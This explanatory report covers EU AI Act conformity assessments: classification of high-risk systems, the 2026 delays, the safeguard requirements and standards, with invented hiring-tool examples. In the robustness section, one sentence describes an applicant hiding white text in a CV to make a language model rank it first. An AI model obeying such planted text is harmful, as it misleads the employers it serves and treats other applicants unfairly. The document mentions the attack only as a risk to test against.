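# Conformity assessment for AI: how checks before market entry work and whether they deter unsafe systems

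## What a conformity assessment is and how it came to be applied to AI

A conformity assessment is a check, completed before a product goes on sale or into use, that it meets the legal requirements that apply to it. In the European Union, makers of toys, machinery and medical devices have worked with such checks for decades. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, extends them to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. The provider is responsible for the assessment. The Act uses this term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Deployers, such as employers who use the hiring software, have separate duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start of the provider's duty to assess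 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

A check before sale can stop an unsafe system at the end of its development. It can also deter developers from building one, if they expect the check and so build in safeguards from the start or drop a project that would fail. A regime with accurate checks could still deter almost nobody, for example because developers find it easy to stay outside it.

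### The definition, and what it leaves out

*Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines conformity assessment as the process that demonstrates whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. The AI Act defines it more narrowly, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements in one section of the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*). *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists these requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can therefore pass and still be useless, or harmful in some way that the requirements do not cover.

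Licensing differs from conformity assessment in that a public authority must first grant permission, as medicines regulators do for new drugs. Under a conformity assessment, the developer ordinarily establishes compliance, signs a declaration and starts selling without official approval. In some cases, though, the regime comes close to licensing. Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. The Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* gives this role to a market surveillance authority for biometric systems that go through the notified body procedure and are meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that otherwise police products already on sale. The 2026 amendment also makes the Commission responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain systems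 that its own AI Office supervises and that need a third-party check.

Auditing and certification overlap with conformity assessment but differ from it. An audit examines an organisation's records and practices against a set of criteria, and it can happen at any time and for any purpose. A conformity assessment may include an audit. Certification means that an outside body examines something and then issues a certificate. In the European Parliament and Council's 2008 scheme, certification is one of several activities of assessment bodies, alongside calibration, testing and inspection. Many assessments produce no certificate because the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment and issues its own declaration.

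Liability applies after harm has occurred. The 2008 decision leaves compensation to a separate directive on defective products, under which manufacturers and importers who have sold non-compliant goods owe damages. Lawyers call a check before a product reaches the market *ex ante* and a remedy or control afterwards *ex post*. A developer can face both, and they give it different reasons to be careful. Under liability, the developer has to weigh the chance that someone is hurt, traces the injury to the product and sues. Assessment adds a cost for every covered system, including those that would never have hurt anyone.

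### The European product-safety method

European product law used to put every technical and administrative requirement into the legislation itself. SIQ's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which reproduces the Commission's history of these rules, calls this the "Old Approach". Legislators had to agree on the details for each product, and meanwhile differing national rules kept goods from crossing borders.

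The "New Approach" resolution, adopted by the member states' ministers in the Council (1985), set out a division of labour that still holds. Legislation would state only the essential safety requirements, and standards organisations would write voluntary technical specifications. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to these standards met the essential requirements, a rule now known as the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer could ignore the standards, but then had to prove in another way that its product met the requirements. Under the 1985 scheme, this required an attestation from an independent body.

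The resolution also barred member states, as a general rule, from controlling products before they went on the market, though directives for special sectors could make exceptions. Authorities would rely on spot checks of goods already on sale. If they found a product dangerous, they could withdraw it regardless of its paperwork, and they then had to report whether the fault lay in the product, in how the manufacturer had applied a standard, or in the standard itself.

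The Council's main concern was trade. It wrote of an urgent need to deal with technical barriers, and on safety it asked that common rules not lower existing and justified levels of protection. The method may still discourage unsafe design, but that was not its main purpose, and its success in opening markets is little evidence either way.

The 2008 decision turned the approach into a general framework for later laws. It contains what the European Parliament and Council call a "menu of modules", a set of ready-made assessment procedures that range from the least to the most stringent. When legislators regulate a new kind of product, they choose from the menu according to the risk, and they are supposed to avoid procedures too burdensome for that risk. The assessor may be a public authority, a notified body or the manufacturer. Even when a notified body takes part, the manufacturer remains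 responsible for seeing the assessment through, on the ground that it knows the design and production process in detail and is best placed to judge them. This reasoning is sensible, but it does not address the manufacturer's interest in a favourable answer, which causes most of the later problems with self-assessment.

The visible result of a conformity assessment is the CE marking, the two letters on the back of a phone charger. Legally, the marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets all applicable requirements and that the manufacturer takes full responsibility for this, though buyers could easily mistake it for an official seal of approval. If a notified body was involved in checking production, its number follows the letters. AI systems will also carry the marking, in digital form if the provider supplies them digitally. According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*,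 the provider must also draw up a written declaration for each system, keep it for ten years, and register the system in an EU database before release if its category requires it.

### How the method reached AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* describes the options the Commission had weighed, which ranged from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system but did not include a general licensing regime. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and took the means of enforcing the requirements from product law.

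For AI inside products that already needed an outside assessment, such as medical devices, the assessor would check the AI requirements along with everything else. For stand-alone software, which had no such procedure, the Commission proposed that providers check their own systems, a procedure called internal control, with an exception for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). The Commission reasoned that regulation of AI was at an early stage, the sector was changing fast, and people who knew how to audit AI were only beginning to appear. Notified bodies would also need time to build up capacity. In the public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, and business associations in particular, favoured self-assessment before market entry combined with enforcement afterwards.

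That combination depends heavily on enforcement. The European Commission called for strong enforcement and estimated that supervision would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, depending on what each country already had. At the lower end, one official probably could not examine many providers' files carefully.

The method also had to be extended to cover AI. A maker of pressure vessels tests for physical danger in a product that is finished when it leaves the factory. The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so its assessments must also address harms such as unfair rejection by a hiring tool, for which there is no equivalent of a load test. Software also changes after sale, so the proposal required a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change beyond what the provider had planned and documented at the first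 assessment.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts began to apply in stages. Bans on certain practices came first, in February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Neither date held. The amending regulation, adopted on 8 July 2026, came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of them. The dates are now:

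- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of sixteen months
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation, a delay of twelve months

The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards, guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for assessment were all late. Going ahead anyway would have raised costs sharply. Without a standard, each provider would have had to work out alone what the law's general wording required of its system, and then defend that interpretation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, one harmonised standard had been published by late October 2026 and the others were still in development.

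As of December 2026, the AI Act has not yet required any provider to complete a conformity assessment. Any claim about the regime's deterrent effect must therefore rest on theory, evidence from other industries, or what developers are doing in anticipation of the requirement.

### Three example systems

Three invented systems show how differently the law treats different developers.

- **A tool that ranks job applicants.** A software firm sells employers a program that scores CVs and puts the candidates in order. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The firm assesses the tool by internal control, with no outside body, and the rules reach it in December 2027.
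- **A facial emotion-recognition system for shops.** Cameras estimate whether customers look pleased, bored or annoyed. This is high-risk too and falls under the same date, but it belongs to the biometric group, where the provider may need a notified body if it has not applied harmonised standards in full. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, so the shop could not use the same cameras to follow the moods of its cashiers. The 2021 proposal would have been much lighter on such a system and required only that customers be informed.
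- **An AI module in a medical imaging device.** The module marks suspected tumours on scans. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, AI counts as high-risk by this route if it is a safety component of a product under listed EU legislation, or is itself such a product, and if that product needs a third-party assessment anyway. The maker already deals with a notified body for the device. It has until August 2028.

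### Four ways to respond

If the developer of one of these systems knows that the safeguards are weak, it can respond to the coming assessment in four ways.

1. It can add safeguards. The hiring firm tests whether its tool marks down women with career breaks, finds that it does, and fixes the scoring before release.
2. It can abandon the project, because a version that would pass costs more than it would earn.
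3. It can avoid the regime, by changing the system's stated purpose, its design, its market or its release date and leaving the safeguards as they are.
4. It can comply only on paper. The firm writes the risk file and signs the declaration, and the tool works exactly as it did before.

Providers have some ways to avoid the assessment. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. The European Parliament and Council state that one lawfully supplied unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model, which gives providers a reason to release early. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Whether a component has a "safety function" now depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and a component meant purely for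 convenience or to optimise performance has none. A maker of imaging equipment might be tempted to describe its module in those terms. This would not always help, since the definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, and a module that is a medical device in its own right can qualify as high-risk without being a safety component. A developer might also skip the assessment, which is illegal, whereas avoiding it may not be, but the effect on people subject to the system is much the same.

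Conformity assessment deters unsafe systems only when it leads developers to add safeguards or abandon projects, and outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. For example, a hundred hiring tools might be on sale before the rules apply. A year later, seventy might carry the CE marking and thirty might no longer be in the high-risk category. Some of the seventy will be safer, while others will only have better paperwork. Developers will have abandoned some of the thirty and relabelled others as scheduling aids.

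Even where projects really ended, the benefit is uncertain. Much of the cost of an assessment is the same whether the system is good or bad, so a small firm with a sound tool and few customers may leave the market while a large firm with a worse tool pays for the assessment and remains. A fall in the number of systems is evidence of deterrence only if there is some sign that the ones that disappeared were unsafe.

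## Which AI systems must be assessed and which fall outside

Under the AI Act, only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. A provider can find out whether its system is high-risk under Article 6 by answering four questions.

1. Is it an AI system at all? The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Other software falls outside.
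2. Is it a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and must that product go through a third-party assessment? If so, the system is high-risk.
3. If not, does its intended purpose include one of the uses listed in Annex III? If it does not, the provider needs no conformity assessment.
4. If it does, does the system meet a condition for exemption under Article 6(3)? A system that meets one, and does not profile people, is not high-risk.

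The fullest guide to which systems must be assessed is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It came out on 19 May, more than three months late. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the delay was a key reason legislators hurried the 2026 amendments through. The draft predates the final amendments and is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is still the best indication of which systems regulators will treat as high-risk.

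### Intended purpose

A system's class depends mostly on its intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. This gives providers a good deal of control over how their systems are classed, which the European Commission tries to limit. For example, a firm might sell a general office assistant with terms of service that forbid use in recruitment, but run adverts that show a manager asking it for the five best applicants. The Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk, because a bare disclaimer does not count when the rest of the presentation promotes the use. It would do the same if the firm marketed the assistant for every kind of work and never consistently excluded recruitment. To avoid the high-risk class, the firm has to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its materials.

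The developer can then leave the assessment to its customers. An employer that turns the assistant into a hiring tool changes its intended purpose, so under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider and must do the assessment. The original developer would normally have to help by handing over technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The employer must then assess a system whose training and testing it knows little about. It may well drop the plan, or go ahead without telling anyone.

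How capable or autonomous a system is matters much less than what it is for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, examined AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with outside tools. They concluded that the legal treatment of an agent depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software generally is not, although it may be far more capable and could do more damage. (Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which such agents run.)

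### The product route

Annex I lists laws, not individual products. These laws cover toys, lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and much else.

A component can qualify as a safety component because the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with a system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts equipment down. It can also qualify because its failure would be dangerous, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only adjusts the heating schedule to the household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

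Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission still treats these products as meeting the condition about third-party assessment, so an AI safety component inside them is high-risk. But the European Parliament and Council have confirmed that the manufacturer may continue to choose self-assessment, so a toy can contain a high-risk AI system that no outside body has examined.

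### What the 2026 amendments narrowed

The narrower definition of a safety component probably exempts few dangerous systems, since a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one. It mostly helps makers of products such as smart thermostats and washing machines, who could not tell whether the old definition covered them. Another new paragraph exempts products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

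The legislators made a bigger change for machinery, moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B, which get their AI requirements from their own sector's law. The Commission must now add requirements matching the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an industrial robot with an AI-controlled safety stop will still face AI requirements, but it will show compliance under machinery law. How much protection remains depends on how closely the Commission follows the AI Act.

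Products that stay in Section A, including medical devices, may also get some relief. Where a product law already gives equal or better protection on some point, the Commission can limit the corresponding duty in the AI Act, provided that overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A system that benefits remains high-risk and still needs an assessment, because the Commission cannot limit the article that contains the duty to assess.

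### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III deals mainly with stand-alone software. It names eight areas, and within each of them only certain uses are high-risk.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; sorting people by sensitive attributes; emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
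| Education | Admissions; evaluating learning; choosing a student's level; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
| Employment | Recruitment; decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by personal traits; monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; life and health insurance pricing; emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Predicting victims or offenders; polygraphs; weighing evidence; profiling in investigations |
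| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of people seeking entry; examining applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges and mediators; influencing elections or referendums |

The list is exhaustive, so a school that uses AI to plan its lunch menus falls outside it. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a full new law.

The entry on credit covers only natural persons, so a tool that scores the creditworthiness of companies from their accounts falls outside. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo also falls outside, because it only verifies identity. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, the European Commission regards it as a remote identification system.

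Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system anyway. Splitting a system into modules that look harmless does not exempt it either, because the Commission assesses the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. It applies the same rule to groups of AI agents that pass work to one another.

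### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a report, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
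- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions, without evaluating the case itself.

The legislators assumed that such systems do not materially influence decisions, and nobody has to test this assumption for a particular system. The European Commission states that there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, and it accepts that some risk may remain. To limit that risk, it interprets the conditions narrowly.

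Systems that profile people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health, performance at work or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

The Commission classifies twenty example recruitment systems, of which nine are high-risk, six fall outside the list and five are exempt. It chose them to illustrate the rules, so the proportions may not match the market. Software that ranks candidates is high-risk, as is software that targets job adverts at particular social media users. A program that helps an applicant tailor a CV falls outside the list because the applicant controls it. An interview scheduler is exempt. A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if the software determines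 which qualifications the job needs.

A provider that relies on the exemption must record its reasoning before release and enter the system in the EU database. The record must state the intended purpose, the listed use and the condition that applies, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The 2026 amendments kept both duties but reduced the information that providers must enter in the database. The Act's other obligations for high-risk systems do not apply to the exempt system.

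### The three example systems

The tool that ranks job applicants scores people on their suitability. This is profiling, so the exemption does not apply even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The firm could avoid assessment by removing the ranking and selling a program that only files CVs in a searchable database, because that program would not score anyone. Calling the ranking tool a scheduling aid would not exempt it, and an authority that looked at the output would quickly see that it still ranks applicants.

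The shop's emotion-recognition system evaluates individual customers, so an exemption looks very unlikely for it too. The provider could avoid assessment by inferring mood from customers' typed messages instead, since the Commission does not count typed text as biometric data when a system analyses only its content and style. That change might do some good, because customers choose to write messages but mostly have no say in whether a camera reads their faces.

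The medical imaging module falls under the product route, which has no Article 6(3) exemption. Calling the module a convenience would not help its maker avoid assessment either, because the European Commission counts a false negative as a failure, and a false negative here is a missed tumour, which endangers health.

### Systems already on the market

Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, if the first unit of an AI system reached the EU market early enough, every later unit of the same type and model can be exempt from assessment. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities.

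If the hiring firm first sold its tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged tool without an assessment, but waiting until January 2028 would mean a full assessment. The regime could therefore temporarily lead firms to release half-tested products sooner. Firms with sound products have the same reason to hurry, so a rush of releases in autumn 2027 would not show that developers were hiding problems.

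Any significant change to an exempt system's design brings the full set of duties, including the assessment, so the exemption is worth more for products that rarely change. A scanner may stay the same for a decade, but a hiring tool that never changes will probably lose its customers to better ones. Recital 39 is slightly inconsistent about how much change is allowed, because it first refers to a design that "remains unchanged" and then only to significant changes. Either way, the exemption can discourage improvement. A provider that discovers a bias in its old tool may have to redesign the scoring to remove it and could lose the exemption as a result, so the AI Act can give it a financial reason to leave the bias in place.

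### Development before release

The duty to comply begins when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own recruiters is therefore covered once it starts using the tool. Before either step, a developer can design, train and test a high-risk system without a conformity assessment, even in real-world conditions, subject to safeguards. The Act already allowed real-world testing for the uses in Annex III, and the 2026 amendments extended it to AI in regulated products.

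The regime therefore does not directly stop anyone from building an unsafe system. It discourages building only if developers consider the assessment when they choose their projects. Those who plan to sell in the EU have good reason to consider it then, because some requirements, such as those on training data, are hard to meet once a system is finished. A developer that ignores the assessment until the end has already spent the development money, so it will compare only the remaining cost of compliance with the expected sales. It may then finish a project that it would not have started had it counted the full cost. A developer that keeps its system in the laboratory has no assessment to prepare for, so this check does not prevent any harm that the system causes there.

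### Providers classify themselves

No authority approves a provider's classification in advance, and a provider that decides its system is not high-risk saves nearly the whole cost of compliance. This conflict of interest arises earlier than the one in self-assessment and is arguably worse, because the provider doesn't even have to produce the file on safeguards that self-assessment requires.

Some of the classification tests leave providers little room to influence the result through wording, and authorities can check the classification later. The European Commission rates a provider's control over the "safety function" test as high, because the provider defines the system's purpose. It rates control over the test of dangerous failure as lower, because the result depends on how the system behaves. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning, evaluate the system themselves,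 order the provider to bring it into compliance, and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules.

These checks work best against providers that have been fairly open. A firm that claims the Article 6(3) exemption admits that its system has a listed use and leaves a database entry that an authority can look up. A firm that decides its product is not a recruitment tool makes no entry, because the duties to document and register apply only to those who claim the exemption. An authority may never hear of the product unless a customer, a competitor or a rejected applicant complains. The database will therefore miss firms that wrongly deny having a listed use, and an authority with few staff will probably spend its time on the firms that registered.

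Customers may put some of the missing pressure on sellers. An employer that buys a supposedly low-risk tool and uses it to rank applicants may have changed the tool's intended purpose, and so become its provider. Large employers with legal departments are likely to ask about this before they buy, but many small ones won't know that they need to.

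## What safeguards are checked, and against which standards

A provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and must run a quality management system under Article 17. These articles contain very few numbers. They mostly require a result, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, or an activity, such as testing, and leave the provider to decide how much is enough. The firm that sells the tool for ranking job applicants would have to make many of these decisions.

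### Risk management and data (Articles 9 and 10)

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, takes measures against them, and revises the analysis when data from actual use come in. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it could not remove, and give deployers the information and training they need.

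The hiring firm might find that its tool has learned from past decisions to mark down people with gaps in their CVs, many of them women who took time off to raise children. It could delete the variable that measures gaps, but the tool might still infer the gaps from employment dates, so the firm would have to test again. Good evidence would be a risk register that names the problem and the people it affects, test results from before and after the fix, and a manager's decision on the remaining risk.

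That last decision is the hardest to check because the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not specify to whom. Applicants would suffer if the firm chose not to pay to reduce the risk further. The provider must also test against metrics and thresholds that it defined in advance. This stops it from setting the pass mark after seeing the score, but it can still set a low one.

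Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test the system. The provider must document where the data came from and how it labelled and cleaned them, look for gaps and biases, and take measures against biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the place and setting where deployers will use the system. If the hiring firm trained its tool on applications to German engineering companies, it would need more data before selling the tool to Portuguese hotels.

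An authority could ask for a breakdown of the data by sex, age and other characteristics, with test results for each group. The firm may not have this information, since few CVs state a person's ethnicity. The Act allows providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A harder problem is that a tool trained on past hiring decisions can copy the prejudices of the recruiters who made them, even if the data are complete and free of clerical errors.

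### Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13)

The provider must prepare the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It describes the system's design, data, testing, risk management and plan for monitoring after sale, and lists the standards that the provider applied. The Act lists the topics to cover but leaves the level of detail fairly open. Small companies can use a simplified form. The documentation serves as the evidence, so an assessor has to judge whether it matches the product.

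Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, in enough detail to help people spot dangerous situations and monitor how it works. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires logs to include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for hiring tools. A log that showed only when recruiters signed in would barely help someone find out why an applicant came last. A more useful log would include the model version, the score and any change the recruiter made. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the log may be gone if an applicant complains after eight months.

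Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and that the instructions cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and the arrangements for human oversight. An assessor can easily confirm that the instructions cover each topic, but this does not show that deployers will understand them. For example, a busy recruiter might not realize from the instructions that scores of 71 and 74 mean practically the same thing. The hiring firm could find out by trying the instructions on a few recruiters, but Article 13 does not explicitly require such a test.

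### Human oversight (Article 14)

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take.

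A button that lets recruiters change the ranking is easy to build and show to an assessor. The hiring firm could test whether oversight works by giving recruiters 50 rankings with deliberate mistakes and counting how many they correct. If they miss 40, the button has not helped much. The Act doesn't require this particular test or set a pass mark for it. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

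### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

In machine learning, accuracy means the share of predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. In its request for standards, the Commission explained that accuracy is a system's ability to perform the task for which its provider designed it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices involved in showing this: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. Each involves a judgment about which mistakes matter. The paper gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app could score about as well across the whole population by telling everyone they were healthy.

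An invented test of two versions of the hiring tool shows how much these choices matter. The firm runs both versions on 1,000 past applicants. A panel of recruiters had judged 200 of them suitable. There were 200 applicants who had taken a career break, and 40 of them were suitable, the same 20% share as among the other applicants.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted, out of 200 | 140 | 180 |
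| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted, out of 800 | 60 | 120 |
| Accuracy (share of all applicants sorted correctly) | 88% | 86% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants shortlisted) | 70% | 90% |
| Shortlisting rate, without a break / with a break | 20% / 20% | 28% / 38% |
| Recall, without a break / with a break | 75% / 50% | 90% / 90% |

Only version A passes if the firm requires 87% accuracy, and only version B passes if it requires 80% recall. The verdict on fairness also depends on the measure. Version A passes a test that compares shortlisting rates because it shortlists the same share of both groups, yet it misses half of the suitable people with a career break and only a quarter of the suitable people without one. Version B finds 90% of the suitable people in each group, but it fails that test because it also shortlists a larger share of unsuitable people with career breaks than of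 unsuitable people without them. An employer that wants few interviews might prefer A, while a suitable applicant returning from parental leave would prefer B.

The results also depend on the test data. Version A's figure of 50% comes from 40 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Accuracy also changes with the share of applicants who are suitable. If a new customer gets only 50 suitable applicants in every 1,000, version A's accuracy rises to about 91% with the same error rates, although the tool is no better, and a program that rejected everyone would score 95%.

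The technical documentation must list and justify the metrics and state the expected accuracy, overall and for relevant groups. This makes it harder to hide a bad result for one group, if the provider measures it. But Article 15 doesn't settle whether the firm should sell A or B. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that providers will default to superficial tests suited to comparing models, and pay too little attention to harm in actual use. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, but the researchers found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

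Robustness means the system copes with errors and unexpected inputs. The hiring firm could feed the tool CVs with spelling mistakes, odd layouts or translated job titles, and see whether the ranking changes. If the tool continues to learn after release, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, such as the tool learning from hires it recommended. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data. An applicant might also hide white text in a CV that tells a language model to rank the CV first. The firm can test for tricks it has thought of, and under the Act it decides how many are enough.

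### The quality management system (Article 17)

Article 17 requires the company to have written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and to state clearly who is responsible for what. The hiring firm, for example, would need a rule about who can approve a new version of the ranking model and which tests must come first. The evidence is the rule and records that staff followed it. A company with ten employees can do this more simply than a multinational, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires.

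### How standards are meant to make the requirements testable

Harmonised standards could fill in details that the Act leaves open, such as how to choose a metric, how to build a test set or what a log should contain. A provider that follows a standard gets the presumption of conformity only for the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still show that the system falls short.

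The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The European Parliament records that the two organisations missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission updated its request that June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

The first standard was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

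As of late October, the other standards were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* mentions future standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. The draft of EN 18286 went out for comment in October 2025, about a year before its citation. At that pace, another standard would have to go out for comment by about December 2026 to be ready when the rules for hiring tools start to apply. For some systems, the missing standards also affect whether an outside body must take part in the assessment.

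### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 mainly for Article 17, and they present it as a clearer way to show conformity with that article. It is less clear whether the presumption of conformity extends to Article 17. In its revised request for standards, the European Commission tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, insofar as a standard covers them, and Article 17 is outside that range. The European Parliament describes the presumption as covering the "requirements and obligations" that correspond to a standard, which would include Article 17. The difference could matter in a dispute between a provider and an authority. Under either reading, a good quality management system would not prove that the hiring tool treats people with career breaks fairly.

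CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment, defines quality as compliance with the legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, includes customer expectations. A hiring tool that satisfies employers but discriminates against applicants would therefore not meet the draft's definition of quality. The draft covers a system's whole life, including suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

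Providers may already hold a certificate from a certification company for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should establish, run and improve its AI management system. It overlaps with EN 18286, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches the clauses of the two standards. According to CEN's catalogue page for EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), companies can integrate the two to avoid duplicate work.

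An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the standard applies to organisations and was not designed around the Act's requirements. An employer who sees the certificate in a sales brochure might easily mistake it for proof of compliance. EN 18286 is closer to the law, but it is also a standard for organisations, so a company could follow it well and still make a poor tool.

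### A trial self-assessment

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out a structured self-assessment on the facial emotion-recognition system in RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. Since there were no finished standards, they used a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, written before the AI Act was final. In an earlier attempt, they had found faults in the original software but could not fix them because nobody maintained it any more. This time they rebuilt the system, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

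The rebuilt system sorted faces into four emotions and got 53.88% right. Its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The entropy of its predictions was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model therefore assigned almost equal probability to each emotion, which the accuracy figure in the documentation did not show. The photographs also came without information on age, sex or race, so nobody could test for fairness.

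They added a third collection of photographs, labelled the images by demographic group and replaced the model with a much larger one. They also trained it on altered images that imitated bad lighting and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, and the system passed on reliability and fairness.

This is decent evidence that an assessment can lead developers to add safeguards, at least when they want to find faults. Autischer and colleagues had no product launch to protect. It is weaker evidence that a pass means a system is good:

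- Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was 45.61%, far below the overall minimum, and the system passed on fairness anyway. The researchers could not find more training data for this group and reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience. They accept that a system for other settings would need to fix this first, and a shop would certainly have older customers.
- Blurred images brought accuracy down to 54.89%. The researchers considered this acceptable because the operator can control the quality of the images.
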